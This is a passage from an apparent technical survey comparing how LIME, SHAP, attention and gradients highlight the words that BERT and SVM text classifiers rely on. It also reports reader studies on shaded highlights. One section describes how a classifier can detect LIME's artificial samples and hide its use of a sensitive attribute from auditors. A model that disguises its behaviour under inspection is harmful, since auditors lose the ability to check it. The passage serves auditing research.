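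*S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 explanations of one random forest prediction on medical data, each based on 1,000 samples and limited to five features. Only three features appeared consistently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) similarly counted how often each word reached the top three in 100 runs on a newsgroup post about electronics or cryptography. Such a count is more informative than a single explanation because it separates words that always appear from those that appear by chance.

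*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) used LIME to explain predictions by three transformers, BERT and two related models, and varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000. With fewer than 4,000 samples, slight changes in the number gave very different explanations for film reviews from IMDB. Lai, Cai and Tan used 1,000 samples for every text in their comparison of methods, so LIME may have highlighted some of the words in the hotel reviews by chance. However, hotel reviews are usually shorter than IMDB reviews, so the same threshold may not apply.

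Random error in a coefficient shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so it is about 2.2 times as large with 1,000 samples as with 5,000. The error hardly matters for a word far ahead of the rest, but it can affect which words just make the top ten. Suppose the tenth word has a true coefficient of 0.031 and the eleventh 0.030, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the eleventh word will overtake the tenth in about 43% of runs. Using 20,000 samples instead of 5,000 would halve the errors, but the order would still be wrong in about 36% of runs.

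Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. The number of samples their proof requires is far too large to be practical. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes the factor e^(10/ν²), which is about 3 × 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. In their experiments on short texts, 5,000 samples were enough, so the true requirement is much smaller. But the proof doesn't give a usable estimate for a given review, and *S-LIME* also notes that the right number is hard to know in advance without repeated runs.

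A developer can check whether LIME's highlights are stable by running it about ten times with different random seeds and comparing the top ten words. If the lists differ, the developer can increase the number of samples until they agree, or highlight only the words that appear in nearly every run. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the seed, or sampling without randomness, to make explanations consistent. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible but no more accurate. A word that reached the top ten by chance will appear there in every run, so the developer can no longer see that it is unstable.

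Running LIME repeatedly can detect only random error. The zero weight for "bad" comes from the form of the surrogate, so it would stay at zero with any seed, even with a million samples.

### Texts nobody would write

LIME shares the main weakness of the deletion test because the surrogate learns from the classifier's behaviour on damaged texts. One sample that ELI5 generated from the post about kidney stones begins "As my kidney , isn' any can".

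Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how well BERT classifiers cope with such texts. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to answer questions about a passage:

| | Film sentences | Sentence pairs | Questions on a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole texts | 87.8% | 90.9% | 69.1% |
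| Drop with one token deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Drop on LIME's samples | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

The table shows that LIME explains BERT mainly through texts on which BERT is much less reliable than usual. The drops don't prove that BERT made mistakes because the texts were strange, since a person would also make more mistakes with half of the words missing.

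One remedy is to fill the gaps left by deleted words with plausible replacements, which BERT can supply because it was trained to predict hidden words. An earlier method scored single words by replacing each one with BERT's predictions and averaging the change in the classifier's output, weighted by the probability of each prediction. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this improved on plain deletion.

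They give two reasons. First, deleting one word does little damage, as the table shows, so there is little to repair. Second, replacing a word introduces an error of its own when the word is easy to guess. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98 as the missing word. The sentence with the replacement is then almost always the original one, so the score of "stepping" is close to zero for any classifier. Across the three tasks, BERT's first guess was the original word in roughly 49 to 65% of cases.

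Filling the gaps did slightly improve LIME, whose samples are missing far more words. Pham and colleagues replaced all of a sample's missing words with BERT's top predictions and compared this version with ordinary LIME on film reviews. They deleted the 10, 20 or 30% of words that each version ranked highest, trained new classifiers on the remaining text and measured their accuracy. Accuracy was consistently slightly lower for the version with BERT's replacements, so the words it ranked highest carried more information about the sentiment. But it agreed slightly less with the words that people had marked, with an F1 of 0.557 against 0.568 for ordinary LIME.

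The lower agreement is weak evidence because it concerns plausibility. The retraining result is better evidence but still indirect, since it shows that the chosen words are useful for the task, while the original classifier may have used others. Pham and colleagues had a good reason to avoid the ordinary deletion test. In their experiments, it favoured methods that delete words, and a version that replaced words with BERT's suggestions favoured the method that also replaces words this way. LIME computes its scores from texts with deleted words, so a deletion test may favour it too.

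### Classifiers that return only a label

LIME needs probabilities, but the linear SVM that Lai, Cai and Tan trained on the hotel reviews returned only a class. They therefore gave LIME a probability of 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other.

Reducing the SVM's score to a label discards most of the information in the score. A word that moves the score from −3 to −1 has no effect on the label, while one that moves it from −0.1 to +0.1 changes the output from 0.999 to 0.001. The surrogate's coefficients then reflect how often a word changes the label in the random samples, which depends on both the word's contribution and how close the samples are to the boundary.

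When the SVM confidently classifies a review as deceptive because of many small cues, most samples still contain enough of these cues to keep the label. If all 1,000 samples kept it, every coefficient would be exactly zero. If only 20 changed, those 20 would determine all the highlights, and a new seed would give a different 20. Reviews with clear evidence would therefore tend to have the least reliable highlights.

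A developer can avoid this loss with a linear SVM by converting its score into a probability or fitting the surrogate to the score. Some commercial services return only labels. In that case more samples help, and the developer should check how many of them changed class before trusting any colours.

### Classifiers built to mislead LIME

LIME's samples don't look like real texts, so a dishonest developer can build a model that treats the two differently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) did this with tables of personal data in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Their models used a sensitive attribute such as race for real records but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked like one of LIME's artificial samples. LIME's explanations usually pointed to the harmless feature.

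The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues used to inflate deletion scores works on the same principle. LIME's samples are easy to detect in text because the average sample lacks half of its words. The surrogate can fit the classifier well and still miss the manipulation, since nearly all of its samples trigger the harmless behaviour, which it may imitate perfectly.

As with manipulated attention, the risk is greatest for auditors of a model that someone else controls. Auditors can edit whole texts by hand and check whether the output changes as LIME's highlights would suggest. The edited texts should still read naturally, as when "the city" replaces "Chicago".

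### Checking the fit

LIME's package returns two numbers that help to judge an explanation. The first is the surrogate's prediction for the original text, which in the "not bad" example is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The second is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ π (y − surrogate's prediction)² / Σ π (y − average y)²

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. For "not bad", R² is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, a clear warning of a poor fit. A low R² can also be harmless, because the package calculates it after reducing the surrogate to the selected words. A long review with many small cues can therefore have a low R² even if the ten coefficients are accurate. In that case the highlights are correct but leave out some of the cues.

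ELI5 checks its surrogate on samples it didn't use for fitting. In its tutorial, a nonlinear SVM gives the kidney-stone post a 0.995 probability of being about medicine. The surrogate chose the same class as the SVM for 98.6% of these samples, with samples closer to the post counting more. As a second check, the tutorial deletes six highlighted words, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain", and the SVM's probability for medicine falls to 0.376.

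The same tutorial constructs a classifier that LIME's surrogate can't imitate. The classifier assigns the post to medicine if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. ELI5 correctly highlights "medication" but can't represent the rule about length, and agreement between the surrogate and the classifier falls to 79%. After the tutorial adds a feature for odd length, agreement rises to 100%. A developer can tell from the low figure that something is missing, but has to guess what it is.

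A more worrying problem is that the surrogate can fit well and still give the wrong highlights. ELI5 trained another classifier on fragments of four or five characters and calculated its true highlights directly. The highlights from *TextExplainer* were different, although they looked sensible and the surrogate agreed with the classifier on 92% of samples. The surrogate's probabilities were also as close to the classifier's as in the successful example. *TextExplainer* had made the samples by removing whole words, so they couldn't show which part of a word mattered.

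When ELI5 deleted single characters instead, agreement dropped to 56% with 5,000 samples. It rose to 86% with 50,000 samples, but explaining this one post then took longer than training the classifier. Deleting at most three characters per sample raised agreement to 99.9%, but this was because almost every sample kept its class, which left little to predict.

LIME's samples also don't test whether BERT is sensitive to word order. They keep the remaining words in their original order, so a surrogate can fit them well even if BERT would classify a reordered review differently. A good fit only means that the surrogate approximates the classifier on the kinds of change in the samples.

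All these checks take computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, but explaining one by a large image network took about ten minutes. ELI5's tutorial suggests that a few hundred samples may be enough for a classifier that ignores word order, but BERT uses word order. Ten runs of 5,000 samples at each of three bandwidths would require 150,000 BERT predictions for one hotel review, while attention weights are available after one prediction.

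## How far the methods agree, and which is more faithful

LIME takes far more computation than attention. The extra computation is worthwhile only if LIME highlights different words and those words better reflect what BERT relied on. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan measured how often different methods choose the same words, and several benchmark studies have compared how faithful the choices are.

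### Ten words from a restaurant review

One Yelp review praises a restaurant's chicken burrito and fresh ingredients but warns that seating is limited. These are its ten most important words according to four combinations of model and method, in alphabetical order:

| Model and method | Top ten |
|---|---|
| SVM, coefficients | always, can, even, favorite, fresh, park, prepared, quick, sauce, seating |
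| SVM, LIME | always, and, be, dinner, even, favorite, fresh, quick, the, you |
| BERT, attention | dinner, enough, i, ingredients, me, places, quick, relatively, typically, full stop |
| BERT, LIME | and, cause, enough, favorite, fresh, hot, limited, one, to, watch |

To compare two lists, Lai, Cai and Tan use Jaccard similarity:

overlap = number of words in both lists / number of words in at least one list

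The overlap is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no words in common. It drops quickly, since two lists of ten words that share five have an overlap of only 5/15.

| Lists compared | Shared words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SVM coefficients and LIME on the SVM | 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| LIME on the SVM and LIME on BERT | 3 | 3/17 = 0.18 |
| BERT attention and LIME on BERT | 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 |
| SVM coefficients and BERT attention | 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 |

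The review has about 55 distinct words, so two random lists of ten would share 1.8 words on average. The attention and LIME lists for BERT therefore overlap no more than expected by chance for this review.

### Shapley values

Lai, Cai and Tan also tested SHAP. The rule from game theory behind it is the Shapley value, which divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the classifier's output is the payout. Start with an empty text, add the words one at a time, and record how much the output changes with each. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

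score of word j = average over all orders of (output just after adding j − output just before)

The same invented classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to "not bad", 0.4 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 to the empty text. Adding "not" first changes the probability by −0.1, and adding it second changes it by +0.7, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is +0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and +0.4, which average 0. The two Shapley values add up to the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one, 0.3, as Shapley values always do. The effects of deleting each word alone, 0.7 and 0.4, add up to 1.1.

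A review with 40 distinct words has about a trillion subsets, so SHAP programs have to approximate. Lai, Cai and Tan used the average-review formula for SVMs, a tree-specific method for decision trees, and a gradient-based method for neural networks. "SHAP" therefore refers to quite different calculations for an SVM and for BERT.

### Agreement across three datasets

The study covered 12,000 Yelp reviews, single sentences from film reviews, and the hotel reviews. It tested BERT, the two SVMs, an LSTM with an attention layer, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. BERT was the most accurate on all three tasks. Its lead was widest on film sentences, where its accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 82.6% for the LSTM and 80.8% for the L2 SVM.

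Different methods agree less about a neural network than about an SVM or XGBoost, and this pattern holds beyond the burrito review. For XGBoost, the built-in and LIME lists for that review share nine of their ten words. But on the hotel reviews, the lists that different methods gave for BERT did not overlap much more than random lists.

The other is that LIME's lists for two different models tend to overlap more than the models' built-in lists. Lai, Cai and Tan suggest this is because LIME depends only on a model's predictions, not on how the model works inside. Repeated words may also contribute. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, which makes a frequent word more likely to matter in any model. The burrito review contains "and" three times, and the word is in LIME's top ten for all four models shown but in only one of the built-in lists. So the higher overlap doesn't prove that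 the models rely on the same words.

Whichever method they used, the SVM and XGBoost agreed more with each other than with the neural networks. Several of their other expectations failed:

- LIME and SHAP both treat a prediction as a sum of word effects, yet they didn't consistently agree with each other more than with the built-in scores. The order changed with the task and the model.
- Shorter lists didn't overlap much more than longer ones, so the methods may not even agree on the single most important word. For the top one or two words in film sentences, the built-in lists of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random lists would.
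- Two models that chose the same class didn't always have more similar lists. For the SVM and the LSTM, this was generally true on film sentences, but on hotel reviews the overlap was lower when they agreed, whichever method produced the lists.

Overlap also tended to fall as texts got longer. Part of this drop must be due to chance, because two random lists of ten words share two words on average in a text with 50 distinct words, but only one in a text with 100. A low overlap on a long hotel review is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference between methods than the same overlap on a short text.

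### How varied the highlighted words are

Lai, Cai and Tan also asked whether a method keeps choosing the same words across a dataset. They measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p_w log₂ p_w

Here p_w is the share of all highlights that fall on word w. Suppose a program highlights one word in each of eight reviews. The entropy is 1 if it chooses "chicago" four times and "my" four times, and 3 if it chooses a different word every time.

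Entropy was higher for the LSTM's attention and for BERT than for XGBoost and generally the SVM. Because an SVM's coefficients are fixed, someone reading many reviews would see its strongest words repeated more often than with BERT's highlights. The methods also highlight different kinds of words. On the hotel reviews, the LSTM's attention gave more weight to nouns, while pronouns, which earlier research had linked to deception, were not always prominent.

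### What disagreement can show

If the highlights for BERT and an SVM differ, both sets may be faithful, because the two models may use different words even when they predict the same class.

Two methods can also disagree about one model without either being wrong. Imagine a classifier that starts at a probability of 0.2, adds 0.6 if a review contains "chicago" or "husband", and adds 0.2 if it contains "my". For a review with all three words, the scores are:

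| Word | Drop when deleted alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| chicago | 0 | 0.3 |
| husband | 0 | 0.3 |
| my | 0.2 | 0.2 |

"My" is the most important word in one column and the least important in the other. Both columns are correct, because the left one measures what would happen if a single word were missing, while the right one divides the credit for the whole prediction among the words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) accept that methods will differ in this way when they define importance differently, but point out that most methods are presented as finding the words most relevant to the prediction.

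Some disagreements are hard to excuse in this way. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared methods on an LSTM that sorts news articles, using the top 11 words. Rank agreement, the share of these words that two methods rank in the same position, was mostly below 0.1. This measure is strict, since two lists of the same 11 words in random order would match in one position on average, a score of 0.09. But rank correlations, computed over all the words, were also modest, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods. They were lower, at 0.2 to 0.4, for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a surrogate like LIME's but weights the samples differently.

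Disagreement about direction matters more to someone reading signed highlights. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) explains classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts. It compares SHAP with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For the same word, the two methods often gave scores of different sizes, and sometimes of opposite signs. When the signs differ, a program would colour the word red with one method and green with the other.

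Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that they are faithful, because both can make the same mistake. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports that Neely and colleagues object on similar grounds to using agreement with LIME or integrated gradients as evidence that attention is faithful. Finding out which highlights are faithful requires a test on the model itself.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in the deletion test

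DeYoung and colleagues ran deletion tests on a network that passes BERT's output through an LSTM and then an attention layer. The attention weights come from this added layer, not from BERT's own [CLS] row. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, where high is good, and then sufficiency, where low is good:

| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
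| Checking claims | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME scores best on both measures in all five tasks. Gradients always beat attention on comprehensiveness, but attention is slightly better on sufficiency in every task except sentence pairs, where it is worse than random.

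Attention does best on film reviews, which are the closest of these texts to hotel reviews. Its highlights there are clearly more faithful than random words, but less faithful than LIME's. They were still more plausible than LIME's, because they more closely matched the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280).

LIME's lead is probably somewhat inflated, since deletion tests tend to favour it. It also scored lower than gradients on the clinical-trial articles, with a comprehensiveness of 0.006 against 0.046, though the network there was a poor classifier and didn't use BERT.

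### A benchmark that favours gradients

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ranked the methods differently on an ordinary BERT classifier, though they did not test attention. They replaced the highest-ranked 10% of words with a mask token, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, measuring how well BERT classified the texts at each step. The score is the area under the curve of performance against the percentage of words masked, so a low score means that performance fell quickly and the ranking was good.

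They had to turn each word's gradient into a single number. BERT represents a token with 768 numbers, and the gradient has one entry for each. One option is to take the length of this list, known as the L2 norm, and another is to average its entries. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the token's own vector first. These are some of the results, averaged over five copies of BERT trained from different random seeds:

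| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Blanking out one word at a time | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient, length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input × gradient, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

(On sentence pairs, the Shapley and random rows also have identical standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.)

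Gradient lengths beat LIME on all three tasks, and also did so for both of the simpler networks in the study. But on film reviews, no method was clearly better than random, and LIME was worse than random. Those reviews average 835 tokens, more than BERT can process at once, and the test set had only 199 of them. Results also varied widely between the five copies, with a standard deviation of 13.7 for LIME, so the order in the film-review column is uncertain.

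Averaging input times gradient gives each word a signed score, but those scores ranked words about as badly as chance. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. Positive and negative entries can also cancel in an average, whereas the length counts both. But the length can't be negative, so the faithful version of input times gradient produces highlights without a sign.

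LIME and Shapley values did better on another check, which measured how accurately the scores predict BERT's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues compared each text's scores for the predicted class with its scores for the other classes, and used the difference to predict BERT's probability. On sentence pairs, with uncertain cases given extra weight, the average error was 0.158 for Shapley values, about 0.26 for gradient lengths and 0.276 for random scores. A method that ranks words poorly can therefore still give useful information about the prediction as a whole.

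LIME may do better in one study and gradients in the other because the studies measured faithfulness differently and tested different networks. The choice of dataset alone can't explain it, since both used film reviews and sentence pairs. DeYoung and colleagues deleted at most half of the tokens and recorded changes in probability, while Atanasova and colleagues masked up to all of them and recorded how well BERT matched the correct labels. If removing a word lowers the predicted label's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the first test records a large change, but the second records none because the predicted label stays the same.

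### How the test affects the ranking

Chrysostomou and Aletras used another version of the deletion test, and their results allow a direct comparison of attention with other methods. They deleted words in ranked order until the predicted class changed. The next table gives the share of words they had to delete, averaged over five datasets and two forms of attention. A lower share is better. As in the ERASER study, the attention comes from a layer on top of BERT.

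| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Change when one word is deleted | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Attention | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Input × gradient | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Deleting one word at a time gave the best ranking for BERT, while integrated gradients gave the best one for the LSTM. Attention was the worst method for the LSTM and the second worst for BERT. These are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. With one form of attention, the single-word ranking for BERT required deleting 23% of a film review but 83% of a tweet about drug side effects.

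Single-word deletion did surprisingly well, given that Atanasova and colleagues found the nearly identical method of blanking out one word little better than random. This may be because Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words in the same way when scoring and when testing. Atanasova and colleagues replaced a word's vector with zeros when scoring but used a mask token when testing, and BERT may react differently to the two.

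Highlighting programs also ignore the sign of a score when they rank words, so the top ten can include strong evidence against the predicted class. Deleting such words raises the class's probability, which lowers the comprehensiveness score even when the explanation is perfectly accurate. In *Behind the [MASK]*, deleting words in order of absolute score sometimes raised the probability of dementia for all three models, because the largest scores mostly belonged to words that counted against dementia. A fair test of signed highlights would delete the words for each class separately.

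Bastings and colleagues took a different approach, altering training data so that certain words gave away the label, then checking whether each method ranked those words at the top. On BERT and LSTM classifiers, some of the most popular configurations did badly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. This test doesn't require deciding how much a probability should fall, but it only shows whether a method finds a few decisive words. It is therefore more useful to a developer who suspects a shortcut than to one who wants to explain a prediction based on many weak cues.

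### Larger language models

Researchers have begun to run similar comparisons on large language models, and the ranking of the methods still changes from test to test. *XAI-Units* (2025) used two versions of a language model fine-tuned to respond to trigger words. Two methods, removing one word at a time and sampling Shapley values, gave the best results on both versions, although they had ranked words poorly for BERT in the study by Atanasova and colleagues. Methods based on linear surrogates, such as LIME, handled the model's nonlinear behaviour poorly but still gave reasonable scores. Shapley sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods, so it ran on only 100 examples.

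Single-word deletion has an advantage with trigger words because removing one can change the output by itself. Evidence in a review is usually spread over more words, and no single word proves that a hotel review is fake. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested highlights for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, reading comprehension and the sentiment of film reviews. Its method came first on all three, and every competing method did much worse on the film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment.

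Results like this need some caution because the people who ran the test also developed the winning method. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) also reports the best scores for its own method, on classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-2, among others. It does make the test stricter by also deleting the least important words first, which should barely change the prediction. *PLEX* (2025), which proposes another new method, cites earlier studies that favor different methods. In one, gradients explained BERT more reliably than attention did, while in another, on detecting misogyny, SHAP was more faithful than gradients.

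The tests are still changing. Some recent ones blur each word by an amount that depends on its score instead of deleting whole words, so a method that scores every word highly leaves more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore compares methods on Llama and Mistral with the same amount of information retained, at 19 levels from 5% to 95%.

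## What signed and unsigned highlights tell a reader

Even a faithful score can mislead readers when a program displays it as colour. Readers see only the shades, so what they can learn depends on the palette as well as on the method that produced the scores.

### From scores to shades

After choosing the top ten words, a program has to decide how dark to make each one. A simple rule is

shade = |score| / largest |score|

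Each word's shade is scaled to the largest score, either in the same text or in the whole collection. Suppose "my" has a coefficient of −0.6. If shades are scaled within each text, "my" gets 55% of the darkest shade in a review where the strongest word is "chicago", at −1.1, and 100% in a review where "my" is the strongest word. If shades are scaled across all reviews and "chicago" has the largest absolute coefficient, "my" gets 55% in both.

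Scaling the shades separately within each review gives every review at least one very dark word, even when all the evidence is weak. Using one scale for all reviews gives a word the same shade everywhere if the classifier is linear, which should make the pattern easier to learn, but some reviews will look almost blank. Attention weights need a separate scale for each text because they shrink as texts get longer.

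Unsigned highlights need only one colour. Attention can produce only this kind, because its weights have no sign. Signed highlights need two colours on the same scale. If a program scales them separately, a green word at +0.5 can look as strong as a red one at −1.1, and a reader who compares the two colours will misjudge the balance between positive and negative words.

Varying the shade of highlights may matter little. Lai and Tan showed two groups of readers ten highlights per review, in a single shade for one group and in graded shades of blue for the other. The first group classified 55.9% of reviews correctly and the second 57.6%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.335).

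The legend determines what readers think the colours mean. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the legend for blue highlights showed a scale of importance, while the legend for red and green highlights ran from "Deceptiveness" to "Genuineness". A legend for a linear classifier could also state the intercept.

### The Chicago review in two palettes

The review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay" has the same ten highlighted words in both versions. Here is what a reader can infer from each:

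| What the reader wants to know | Shades of blue | Red and green |
|---|---|---|
| Which ten words have the largest coefficients | Yes | Yes |
| Which of the ten are strongest | Yes | Yes |
| Which class each word supports | No | Yes |
| Which class the SVM chose | No | Usually, from the balance of colours |
| Whether the decision was close | No | Roughly |
| What the other words and the intercept add | No | No |
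| Why a word points to its class | No | No |

The signs also let a reader disagree with how the classifier uses a particular word. "On" is green because genuine reviewers use it to describe where things are, but in this review it occurs in "with very little on hand", which isn't about location. A reader who knows why "on" is green can discount it. In the blue version, the same reader would see only that "on" matters and might take it as evidence for either class.

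The balance of colours is close to the classifier's own calculation. The ten words fill 14 places in the review, since "I" occurs four times and "very" twice. If a program colours every occurrence and makes the shade proportional to the coefficient, the total green minus the total red is

Σ w_j x_j, over the ten highlighted words

For a linear classifier on plain word counts, the signed highlights add up to the score without the intercept and the uncoloured words. A reader who sees much more red than green has therefore done most of the SVM's sum by eye, without needing to understand the words.

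### Readers who can't tell red from green

Red and green are a poor choice for signed highlights because many people confuse them, including roughly one in twelve men of European descent. These readers may see that some words are darker than others but not whether a word counts for or against a class, much as with unsigned highlights.

Before the experiment, Lai and colleagues asked participants what colour a highlighted word was, and they disqualified anyone who failed the attention checks. This makes their comparison of the palettes cleaner, but their results don't apply to readers who can't distinguish the two colours. Most of these readers would find blue and orange easier to tell apart. Underlining the words for one class, or printing a small plus or minus sign beside each word, would avoid relying on hue.

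### More than two classes

Two colours are enough for hotel reviews, but with more than two classes a word's colour depends on which class the program is explaining.

Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, trained a linear classifier on 16,337 Urdu YouTube comments labelled normal, offensive or hateful. A slur could raise a comment's score for "offensive" while lowering its score for "hateful".

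A program can show one signed version of the text per class, which is complete but slow to read, or only the version for the predicted class. It could also give each class its own colour and mark every word in the colour of the class it supports most. This fits on one page, but it hides evidence against a class and any support a word gives to a second class. The hotel-review experiments don't show which option works best, because they all used two classes.

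### Labels in right-to-left scripts

Many programs show importance scores in a bar chart, with each word printed beside its bar. Zia and Malik found that these labels are often unreadable in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, although the scores are correct. SHAP and LIME make their charts with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Matplotlib versions up to 3.10.8 print the letters in the wrong order and, in Arabic scripts, fail to join them.

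To measure the damage, Zia and Malik printed 200 important words in each language and had a text-recognition program read them back. They report the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the original word. A rate of 0 means that the program recovered every word:

| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Common workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Common workaround, 3.11.0 | Their package |
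|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The workaround rearranges the letters before Matplotlib draws them. It never worked for Urdu because it substitutes characters that the Urdu font lacks. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, orders the letters itself, so it reverses text the workaround has already put in order. Code that worked before the update now produces unreadable labels without an error message. Zia and Malik's package avoids this by drawing each label as an image, which screen readers can't read.

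The remaining errors for Urdu come mostly from the recognition program, which scored 0.374 even on a larger, correctly drawn version of the words. Zia and Malik tested no human readers, and they studied charts rather than highlights within a text. When words are coloured within a text, the web browser or word processor draws the letters, and it normally handles these scripts correctly. Zia and Malik also warn that part of an Arabic-script word has no valid form by itself. This applies to highlights too, so a program that explains BERT has to join the word pieces before showing them.

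### How readers misjudge shading

Readers don't judge importance by shade alone, even when the letters are correct and they can see the colours. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) had people rate how important shaded words were in short English texts. Colour saturation had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, which rose steadily with it except near the darkest end. But several features that had nothing to do with the score also changed the ratings:

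- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight characters, after which the effect reversed.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- A word's positive or negative sentiment affected its rating.
- So did the point in the session at which a reader saw the sentence.

The effect of length also depended on how darkly a word was shaded and how common it was. In the Chicago review, "chicago" has seven letters, close to the length readers overrate most, while "I" has one. If both had the same shade, readers would probably think "chicago" mattered more. Such errors could also distort a reader's estimate of the balance between red and green, since a long word puts more colour on the page than a short one with the same score.

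These distortions also occur outside restaurant reviews, the texts used in that study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the test with sentences from Wikipedia and with SHAP scores instead of integrated gradients. Word length and presentation order again had significant effects, as did capital letters and a word's grammatical role. The same effects appeared with random scores, so they don't depend on whether the shaded words are sensible choices.

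The Wikipedia study also found that how important a word seems depends on the shading of the words on either side of it, and on whether those neighbours belong to the same phrase. In the Chicago review, for example, all four words of "I will be back" are red, and a reader will naturally take them as one suspicious promise. But the SVM ignores word order and only adds up four separate coefficients.

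A designer could use ratings from an earlier group of readers to correct for these errors, lightening the words that readers tend to overrate and darkening those they underrate. But the shade would then no longer be proportional to the score, and the correction might not suit other readers. The designer could instead print a small bar under each word, since a bar's length doesn't depend on the word's length. Bars take up more space, though, and make the text harder to read.

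Both studies asked readers how important a word seemed, but did not measure whether they made better decisions. Misjudging a word's shade matters less if readers only need to know which colour dominates.

### Unsigned highlights and the predicted label

Lai and Tan measured decisions directly by having 720 Mechanical Turk workers, in nine groups of 80, each judge 20 hotel reviews after seeing three training examples. The workers earned five cents per review and a 40% bonus for each correct answer. All highlights were unsigned and came from a linear SVM that classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

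Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, gives the exact results. The last two columns show how often readers chose the predicted class when it was correct and when it was wrong:

| Help shown with the review | Accuracy | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Two similar reviews, one of each class | 54.4% | – | – |
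| Highlights in one shade | 55.9% | – | – |
| Highlights in graded shades (heatmap) | 57.6% | – | – |
| Predicted label | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random heatmap | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

Without help, readers did no better than chance. The heatmap alone raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain came from the training examples. One example was a deceptive review in which "my" was highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for reviews with the most "My's" and "I's". The blue highlights could draw attention to those words, but readers had to learn elsewhere that the words suggested deception.

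The random heatmap highlights as many words as the real one, but the words are selected at random, so the highlights contain no information about the review. Adding it to the label still raised readers' accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3%. Readers followed the label more often when it came with highlights of any kind, which made them more accurate because the SVM was usually right.

The real heatmap added another 3.2 points. To see where they came from, split a reader's accuracy into two parts:

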